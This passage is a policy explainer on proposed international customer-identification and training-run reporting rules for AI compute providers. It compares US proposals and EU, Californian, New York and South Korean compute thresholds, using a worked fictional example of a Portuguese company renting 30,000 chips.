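# Common customer-identification and training-run reporting rules for compute providers in proposed international AI agreements

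## What cloud providers can see, and why governments want common rules

Under proposed common rules for compute providers, states would agree on how cloud companies identify customers who rent very large numbers of AI chips, and on when those companies must report a customer's training run to a government or an international body. No such agreement is in force. Parts of the idea exist in national law, mainly in US export controls, and the rest in research papers and policy proposals.

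Compute is the processing capacity for training or running AI models. A compute provider is a company that operates AI chips in data centres and lets others use them, usually as a cloud service. Hyperscalers are the few very large multinational cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether it poses a risk, before and during service.

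### Why frontier training takes thousands of chips, and who owns them

Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and the total measures the size of a training run. No single chip could finish a frontier run in a useful time, so developers split the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast network links. The size of the run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak they reach, times the seconds they run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, working at 34% of their peak. That count looks high, because the H100's advertised peak is about 10^15 operations per second, and at the same 34% about 40,000 chips would be enough. The Biden administration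 chose 10^26 FLOP as a reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Frontier runs have since passed that size. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and in July 2026 its site still listed xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may well have used more compute. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, a newer and faster generation.

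In 2024 the chips for a large training run had to be in one place, but that constraint is loosening. Power and cooling limits now push clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond a single data centre (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will join tens of thousands of chips across several buildings. A regulator who counts chips building by building would therefore miss the largest runs. The earlier proposal by Heim and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to the company that owns and operates the data centres, wherever they are.

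Few organisations can buy hardware on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies and a few AI developers hold much of the rest. The governments of India, Japan and the United Kingdom have also looked at building national capacity.

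The owners of AI chips are often not their users, which matters for any customer check. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among others. Google DeepMind (about 1.6 million) and Meta's AI lab (about 1 million) belong to companies that own vast fleets of chips, and presumably use mostly those, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has mostly owned its hardware. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company planned to reach nearly 1.44 million chips in operation during 2026. SpaceXAI's parent now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

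So a duty to check customers reaches two of these five developers directly. At the other three, the developer and provider mostly belong to the same corporate group, so there is no customer in the ordinary sense. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house use anyway, with extra outside scrutiny, because a company that trains models on its own chips has a strong incentive to report falsely. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's compute probably goes to users other than the top labs, which is why nearly every proposal applies only above some threshold.

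### What a provider knows about a customer

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips of which type a customer has reserved and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on this information, because chip-hours can be converted into an estimate of FLOP. Heim and Fist's group then reviewed providers' privacy policies, interviewed six commercial providers, and sorted the information they found by how easily a customer could disguise it.

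| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine data | How hard each chip and its memory are working | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
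| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Providers do not normally inspect it |

Cloud providers can measure how much compute a customer uses much more reliably than they can establish who the customer is or what the compute is for. The name and credit card on an account may belong to a front company. Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer with enough compute for one enormous model may have trained twenty small ones or served an existing model to the public. Egan and Heim also point out that developers run many experiments along the way, so a project can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. Billing records are therefore more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. If a customer never had enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, it did not do one with that provider.

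Large orders are at least hard to overlook. A customer who wants thousands of linked chips for months, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, usually has to negotiate with a sales team and book ahead. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it.

A provider can sometimes infer what a customer is using its chips for without reading the customer's code. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces characteristic traffic between them, and exchanges little data with the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on records of this kind, and on one public MIT set of more than 3,000 workloads, the classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about that figure. The workloads in such studies were mostly ones the researchers had run themselves, on a narrow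 range of hardware, and a 5% error rate is high when each error may put an innocent company in front of a regulator. The figure is also a poor guide to how well classifiers would work on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing. Some newer chips have a sealed processing area that could one day let a customer prove a fact about a run, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial service.

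### Four roles for providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. One of its comparisons is to airlines, which maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, all on a government's behalf.

Securing means protecting the data centre, its network and its machines so that nobody steals a customer's model or shuts down a service that others depend on. Large providers already do this well enough to stop most opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues judged the usual measures almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

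Record keeping mostly means retaining what the billing system already collects, so that an investigator can later connect a model to the company that trained it. In the paper's scheme, most records stay with the provider until a warrant or a specific legal duty requires the provider to hand them over, and only some events, such as a very large training run, trigger a report in advance.

Verification requires more work from the provider, which must check customers' identities and declarations. For example, if a customer declares that it is training several small models, none of which needs a report, the provider compares the declaration with the customer's pattern of use. If the two do not match, the provider asks questions or refers the case to the regulator.

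Cloud providers can enforce rules because they control the hardware. A provider can withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government, slow a job down, or close an account. To block a particular model, however, the provider would have to see what the customer is running.

These were proposals that used US law as a worked example. Someone would still have to check the providers, and the paper suggests spot checks and perhaps licences for them.

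### Where KYC comes from

KYC is a banking practice. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, requires banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a customer), scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews countries against them, and most countries now place broadly the same requirements on their banks. Egan and Heim describe a mixed record. American banks largely neglected their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, and customers learned to stay under the $10,000 reporting line by breaking up transactions, which is called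 structuring. Compliance with rules on financial crime cost institutions worldwide an estimated $274 billion in 2022. A scheme for frontier compute would involve far fewer customers and should cost far less, but customers would be similarly tempted to split a large job into small ones.

### Whether countries need to agree

The argument for common rules is that people can use a chip from almost anywhere, so a customer whom a provider refuses or reports in one country can rent similar chips in another. Providers under strict rules then lose business to providers under lax ones, and the strict government can no longer see the customers it was worried about. Egan and Heim feared this would happen to the United States if it acted alone. Heim and colleagues added that some states might deliberately attract this business with lax rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate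 taxes.

Both papers offer this as a prediction. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips, so customers had little regulation to avoid. The closest thing to a precedent comes from export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) cited circumvention through data centres in third countries as its reason for a new rule in November 2026. Customers who badly want compute seem to look for it across borders. It is much less clear whether an honest company would move merely to avoid an identity check.

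Common rules would also make split training runs easier to detect, which matters even if nobody moves to escape national rules. A developer could train a model partly with one provider and continue with another in a different country, so that each provider sees a job below the reporting threshold. Only someone with both providers' records, in comparable form, would notice. Providers with data centres in many countries also face contradictory orders when one government demands customer data that another forbids them to send. An agreement could settle which government gets the report.

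An opposing view is that the United States hardly needs other countries' agreement. American companies own most of the large data centres, so even a domestic KYC rule would reach customers around the world. The United States and its allies also dominate the manufacture of advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US controls on these chips apply to destinations worldwide. A government that can withhold the chips can dictate terms to buyers within months, while a treaty might take a decade.

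This is largely right as a description of the present, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that other countries accept it, and in 2025 they did not. After protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The second is that the chips remain hard to replace. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had built a site of that size entirely on Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Chinese chips may do less computing than Nvidia's with the same electricity, but US chip controls give Washington no leverage over a site like that, and China is the country where it most wants leverage. Control of chips gives the United States time, and bargaining power with countries that need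 American hardware, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement with China, which is learning to do without that hardware.

### The designs on offer

The simplest design is for one state to apply its own rules abroad, as the United States does. Its November 2026 rule, now in force, requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

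Allies could instead accept one another's checks, which is called mutual recognition. Heim and colleagues sketch a related plan in which a provider would report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, if that government agreed to share some of the information with the US government. A larger group of countries could follow the FATF model, reviewing one another's enforcement and perhaps reserving the best chips for countries that pass. Both ideas are still research proposals.

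A treaty with its own international agency would go furthest, though no such agency exists. Providers would send their reports to the agency, directly or through governments, and it could match records from different countries to spot a training run that a developer had split between them.

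## Checking who the customer is: the contents of a shared standard

A customer check has to mean roughly the same thing in each country, whether countries accept one another's checks, review them or pool the results. No international text defines such a check for compute providers. Two American documents come closest, a research paper from 2023 and a government proposal from 2024.

Egan and Heim propose a four-part scheme for the United States. The government would set a compute threshold. It would require providers to identify customers above that threshold, keep records and report anyone who matches a "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and diplomats would persuade other countries to adopt matching rules. The threshold would start near the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and officials would revise it regularly. They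 might lower it as better algorithms got the same results from less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling powerful models. One government can revise its threshold alone, but states in an agreement would have to decide who changes the threshold and when. Otherwise, each would revise its own and the checks would come to differ. Egan and Heim would approach Japan and the European countries early, build an organisation like the FATF later, and keep the threat of withholding American chips in reserve.

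The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposal that would carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to counter hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added measures on foreign resellers and foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software, and it includes free trials.

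The proposal's status is unclear. The comment period closed in April 2024, and neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal is easy to find. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind the training reports and the duties concerning resellers, but the basic customer check rests on the order Trump signed himself. A proposed rule isn't binding, so this one is useful mainly as a draft in legal language. US export controls already mention customer checks. A January 2026 rule made "rigorous" KYC procedures by the recipient a condition of some licences to ship advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). An agreement would need to define "rigorous" step by step.

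### Collecting and verifying an identity

Suppose that Ternwick, a fictional company registered in Portugal, wants to rent 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for four months. It belongs to Longmere, a fictional group headquartered in Shanghai, and five founders each own 20% of Longmere. Ternwick rents through a Polish reseller, which rents chips in bulk from an American hyperscaler.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the minimum details to collect from a customer such as Ternwick: names, addresses, the country of incorporation, beneficial owners, the means and source of payment, email, telephone, and the IP addresses the customer uses, with the time of each access. It left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Egan and Heim's list is closer to a bank's and includes proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, a tax number or equivalent,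 a short account of what the compute is for, and each owner's date of birth, nationality and government ID number. States could use lists of different lengths, but they would need at least one identifier in common, either a registration number or a tax number, to be sure that the Ternwick in a Polish file is the same company as the Ternwick in an American one.

The Commerce proposal is looser still on verification. Providers could use documents, other methods or both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. One provider might accept a scanned certificate while another checked the Portuguese company register, and both could say they had complied. Egan and Heim would have providers check domestic and foreign government registries. States would have to agree on what evidence is enough and whether a customer may start using chips before the check is complete.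 The Commerce proposal left the decision on early use to each provider, which could allow restricted or closely monitored use in the meantime.

Ternwick would pass either way. It is a real company with genuine papers.

### Where the owner disappears

It is harder to find out who owns or controls the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Egan and Heim cite the same test from US Treasury rules. None of Longmere's founders reaches 25%, so who counts as a beneficial owner depends on the meaning of "substantial control", on which the bureau was still inviting comments. One provider might list Longmere's chief executive in Shanghai, while another might list Ternwick's managing director in Lisbon, in which case its list of beneficial owners would not show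 Longmere's involvement.

US export controls use other tests. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, to any company in which listed companies together own at least half. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. The controls on advanced chips depend instead on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, official guidance in May 2026 confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to supply these chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is elsewhere.

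| Ownership test | Where it appears | Result for Ternwick |
|---|---|---|
| An individual with 25% or "substantial control" | 2024 Commerce proposal | No owner by shareholding; control depends on the reading |
| At least 50% in the hands of listed companies, added together | Affiliates Rule, under suspension until 9 November 2026 | Restricted only if Longmere, or companies holding half of it, are on the list |
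| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | US controls on advanced chips | Exporter needs a licence |

The headquarters test works best here, but it can also miss a Chinese owner. If an individual in Shanghai owned Ternwick directly, there would be no parent company and the headquarters would be in Portugal. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace ultimate beneficial owners when checking for Chinese headquarters, wherever the customer operates. For an international standard, the safest rule would be to record every company and person in the ownership chain, so that each state could apply its own test to the same facts.

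The reseller adds a second problem, because the hyperscaler's contract, invoices and payment details all name the reseller. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider could sell only to foreign resellers with a written identification programme that met the same minimum standards. The provider would have to send the Commerce Department a copy of the reseller's programme within ten days of a request, certify the programme every year, and drop the reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings. The hyperscaler would know a good deal about the reseller's procedures, but Ternwick's name would normally stay in the reseller's files in Poland. If the reseller recorded the managing director in Lisbon as the owner, the hyperscaler would have little reason to notice.

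The contract also doesn't show who is using the chips. Ternwick could give its passwords to Longmere's engineers, and only their IP addresses might reveal it, if they connected directly from Shanghai.

The Bureau of Industry and Security left another gap in the proposal when it excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from its definition of a US provider, after companies objected that the 2021 order did not cover them. An American provider's Irish subsidiary would count as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's service, but it would seem to fall outside the rules entirely if it rented out its own chips in its own Irish data centre. Ireland could close that gap much more easily than the United States, which is a good practical argument for common rules.

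### Screening, risk and monitoring

Once it has the names, the provider compares them with official lists. Egan and Heim suggest the US sanctions list, the Entity List and the FATF's list of high-risk countries, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Other states keep different lists, and China will not ask its providers to turn away Chinese companies because the United States has listed them. States could still agree on which names to screen, how far up the ownership chain to go, and how often to repeat the search. Each would then add its own lists to whatever short list they shared. Screening covers only the names the provider has recorded, so if Longmere is on the Entity List but missing from Ternwick's file, the search will not find it.

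A customer's risk level then determines how closely the provider examines it. Egan and Heim's warning signs include money from an unclear source, a request for far more compute than today's leading models need, and strong ties to a "country of concern", such as directors with posts at research institutions there. An agreement could include the first two unchanged, but a country that the third describes would be very unlikely to accept it. The Commerce proposal let each provider assess risk for itself, based on its services and customers, so two providers could reasonably give Ternwick opposite ratings.

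The provider also has to monitor the customer after signup. In Egan and Heim's scheme, it would keep a running count of the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing the full check. It would also compare the customer's use with the stated purpose. For this to work across borders, states would have to count chip-hours by ultimate owner. If they counted by account, Longmere could spread its work over ten subsidiaries and keep each one below the threshold. The reseller makes this harder too, because the hyperscaler sees one very large account and may be unable to tell whether the chips serve Ternwick or 200 small firms.

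### Records, reports and refusal

The Bureau of Industry and Security would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it, including how they verified the customer and resolved any discrepancies. In a joint investigation, the shortest national retention period matters most, because a file missing in one country can leave a gap in the evidence even if the other countries kept careful records. Egan and Heim would also have providers record refusals. Other providers would benefit from seeing those records, since a customer who fails one check will probably try somewhere else.

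Egan and Heim's scheme would have providers report customers who look dangerous, and the bureau added reports about what foreign customers do. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to tell its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would name the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations, give start and end dates, and describe the chips and the security around the finished model. The bureau defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so providers could not avoid reporting by choosing not to investigate. The bureau left the exact size of a reportable model to later rules. States would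 have to agree on that size, when the reporting period starts, and which company in a chain of resellers must file.

The last step is refusal, and the proposal would have required providers to decide in advance when they would decline a customer, when they would close an account, and how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts through two "special measures", one for a particular foreign person and the other for everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where significant numbers of people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or resold them for that purpose. Either measure would have lasted up to a year, with extensions. Providers would have had 180 days before they had to act, in which time a customer like Ternwick could have finished its training run.

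A measure against a whole jurisdiction would be highly contentious within an agreement, because one member could use it to cut off another member's companies. Members would need common grounds for such measures, a way to appeal them, and comparable penalties for providers that ignore the rules. The American draft set the maximum civil fine at the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. On a contract for 30,000 chips, only the second amount would be large enough to be a serious penalty.

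### Every foreign customer, or only the large ones

The Commerce proposal applied to foreign customers of any size. That scope makes sense against hackers, who can do a lot of damage from one cheap server. Egan and Heim worried mainly about frontier models, so they would reserve full checks for the few customers who use frontier amounts of compute. They accept that this misses some dangerous work, including small specialised models that could help design chemical weapons. They think checking everyone thoroughly would burden industry and collect more information than anyone could use.

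A customer can also avoid a threshold by splitting its chips among several accounts. If Longmere held ten accounts with 3,000 chips each, a provider would need to know who owned them to add them together, but each might be too small for a full check. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two American efforts, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold. That seems the better model for an agreement, as long as providers start looking for owners well below the threshold. It would still miss training runs split between providers.

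Limiting checks to "foreign" customers would also cause problems in a shared standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all "US persons", a term that included companies formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. If every state copied this approach, no state would check its own companies. Portuguese providers would not check Ternwick, because it would be a domestic customer. Longmere could also set up a Delaware company with a manager in Texas, and the exemption would apply if the provider decided that the manager was the only person with substantial control. Egan and Heim's scheme depends on the amount of compute, regardless of the customer's nationality, and would be much easier to use in other countries.

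### Industry's objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include global cloud companies, asked the government to drop the customer check or narrow it sharply. Writing for the Chamber, Voci (2024) argued that serious attackers lie about their identity or break in with stolen passwords, so the check would burden honest customers and barely slow attackers. This is a strong argument against checking every customer to stop hackers. It is much weaker in the Ternwick case, because nobody can quietly steal the use of 30,000 chips for four months, and an order that large goes through a sales team.

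Voci warned that providers would need new compliance teams and that small firms would struggle to pay for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated the total cost at about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year, for 25 to 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which the bureau did not expect the rule to affect. The bureau also assumed that each provider opens 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spends 20 minutes, or about $39, on each. The largest providers surely open many more, and tracing Longmere's ownership would take longer than 20 minutes, so neither end of the range is a reliable guide to the actual cost.

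The bureau offered some relief by letting resellers in the United States adopt their supplier's programme. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could also apply for an exemption from the identity check, though it would still have to report training runs. The Chamber much preferred this second option, but it would fit badly into an international standard because an exempt provider might have no identity check for other countries to accept. Egan and Heim's answer to the cost objection is more convincing. The customers above a high threshold are few and have already given most of the same information to their banks, and the providers are rich.

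The Chamber, like Egan and Heim, feared losing customers to foreign providers, which generally do not verify identities. Voci wrote that cloud companies, unlike banks, have no worldwide identification standards, and that European governments already suspicious of American access to data would have another reason to favour local suppliers. This is an objection to the United States acting alone, and matching rules in Europe would answer much of it. They would not remove the conflict with privacy law or the problem of providers in countries that do not join the agreement.

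Voci also pointed out that providers cannot see much of the information required in the training reports, such as a customer's training methods and security practices. An agreement would do better to get those details from the developer. The Chamber's version would have providers report only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure, and only for customers who used, for example, 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within three months. Ternwick's 30,000 chips, running at 34% of their peak speed, would need nearly four months to perform that many operations, so the provider would report nothing.

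The Chamber also suggested checking only customers from countries of concern or, failing that, exempting customers from allies and close trading partners. Portugal is a NATO member, so the exemption would cover Ternwick and nobody would have to ask who owned it.

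## Training-run thresholds and reports in different jurisdictions

Customer checks establish who is renting chips, but governments may also want to know when a customer uses them for a very large training run. Several laws now set a training-run threshold, an amount of compute above which a model or its developer falls under special rules. The European Union, California and South Korea have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All four place the duties on companies that develop or operate AI models, so adopting the same threshold would not require compute providers to report anything.

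### The thresholds now in law

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Who has the duty | What they report | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers that put the model on the EU market | Estimated compute and the method behind the estimate | European Commission, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it |
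| California (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Serious safety incidents; large developers also report risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days for incidents and usually every three months for internal risks |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, plus the owners of large developers | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours for incidents, usually every three months for internal risks and every two years for owners |
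| South Korea (in force) | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Operators of the AI system | How they manage its risks | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| United States, 2023 order (revoked in 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, and cloud providers with foreign customers | Large training runs | Commerce Department |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, is among the most advanced once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the legal text as of 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold. According to the National Law Review, amendments in 2026 postponed some of the Act's other duties but not these. The Commission has been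 able to fine developers since 2 August.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, since they reserve chips long in advance. A developer whose estimate exceeds the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the Commission may learn about a model before its training has started. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

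The AI Act calls these developers "providers", a term easily confused with "compute providers". An EU "provider" develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no duty to notify.

California uses a compute threshold to determine which developers have duties, but it doesn't require anyone to report a training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. None of these documents has to state how much compute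 the developer used.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a frontier model. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York added an ownership statement, similar to part of a customer check, in which a privately held large developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it. If Ternwick, the fictional Portuguese company from the previous section, came under this law, it would have to name all five of Longmere's founders, whose 20% stakes fall below the 25% threshold in the 2024 Commerce proposal.

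South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that contains its threshold took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Operators of AI systems above 10^26 FLOP may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report on how they have done so (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). These rules apply only if the system also meets other criteria, including the use of state-of-the-art technology (ZwillGen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The government also promised to suspend fines temporarily (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025).

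### Developers report, providers mostly do not

The 2023 US order, since revoked, went furthest towards reports from providers, and it led to the Commerce proposal on foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a further reporting duty for clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had very fast internal connections. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their peak, and at 40% utilization such a cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. Ansari thinks the order showed that reports from cloud providers are feasible, but this seems generous because the rule on foreign customers apparently never got past the proposal stage.

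The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer who used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the law California passed a year later does not include this requirement. New York's law doesn't include it either. Davis Wright Tremaine note that under that law, a company that only hosts or deploys other companies' models is not a frontier developer.

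Ternwick's case shows why it matters who files the report. Its four-month run would use about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, about ten times the EU threshold. Ternwick would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe. But if Longmere took the finished model to Shanghai and never offered it in Europe, the AI Act would not require a notification, and neither the Polish reseller nor the American hyperscaler would have to report the run to anyone.

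Developers also calculate their own totals, and Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that auditors examine how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to their customers, but it classes such audits as "novel" and moderately effective. A report from the provider would give a regulator a second number to compare with the developer's. This would be most useful when the developer rents its chips, since a company that trains on its own hardware would supply both numbers.

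### How to count a training run

The formula behind the estimates in the first section is

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds.

Suppose that a developer uses 16,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reaches 40% of that peak (the utilization). Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

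The run is five times the EU threshold and half of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

The Commission also accepts an estimate from the model's design. For many language models, the total is about 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) × the number of tokens (pieces of text in the training data). A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the example. A compute provider normally knows neither count, so it can use only the chip formula. A regulator who received chip records from the provider and both counts from the developer could calculate the total both ways and ask about any large difference.

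Neither formula specifies which operations belong to the model. The table shows how much the example's total changes under different assumptions, applied one at a time.

| What changes | Total | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 5 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 10 × 10^25 | All operations count equally | No weighting by precision |
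| Private synthetic data | 8.3 × 10^25 | Included, even the discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning, half as large as the main run | 7.5 × 10^25 | Included, except for some auxiliary models | Included |
| All experiments and failed runs | 10 to 20 × 10^25 | Mostly excluded | Not mentioned |

Chips such as the H100 perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. A developer that could perform 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers could therefore perform almost exactly 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. A provider that saw only chip-hours would not know which precision the developer had used, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. The Commission counts each operation as one, whatever its precision. States could instead count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, which would bring the 8-bit total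 back to 5 × 10^25.

Developers often use one model to generate synthetic training data for another and keep only the best of it. If the developer doesn't publish this data, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all of it, including what the developer discarded. If the developer does publish it, the guidelines exclude that compute, because others could not distinguish the data from ordinary public text. Generating the data can take more compute than the training itself. For models of the same size, generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so a developer who generates ten tokens for each one it keeps uses more than three times as much compute to generate the data as to train on it. The table assumes that a fifth of the training data is generated this way.

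In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. California and New York explicitly include this stage. The Commission includes any compute that directly changes the model's parameters, but excludes compute used to train separate models that score the attempts. The state laws don't specify whether to count training those scoring models, so two honest developers could count the same reinforcement learning differently.

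*Experiments and failed runs.* Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses two to four times as much compute as its final run, which would put the example at 1 to 2 × 10^26. The guidelines exclude research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, so an abandoned training run would probably be excluded if nothing from it went into the final model. The cloud company would still have billed for that run, so a provider's total should normally be higher than the developer's even when both are accurate.

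Later changes to a model can also bring it over a threshold. The EU guidelines treat everything the original developer does after the main run as part of the same model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's definition includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data) that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that slightly fine-tuned someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model would become a frontier developer. Under the EU guidelines, it would have to use nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the modification before taking on a developer's duties. California's failed 2024 bill set a fixed threshold for this situation of 3 × 10^25 operations, according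 to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

No method will give an exact total, especially before training ends. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which is too small to affect whether Ternwick's run crosses the EU threshold. But if the threshold were 10^26, a good-faith estimate of a run whose true total was 1.06 × 10^26 could fall on either side of it. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting would have an incentive to choose the lower estimate.

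### What states could agree on

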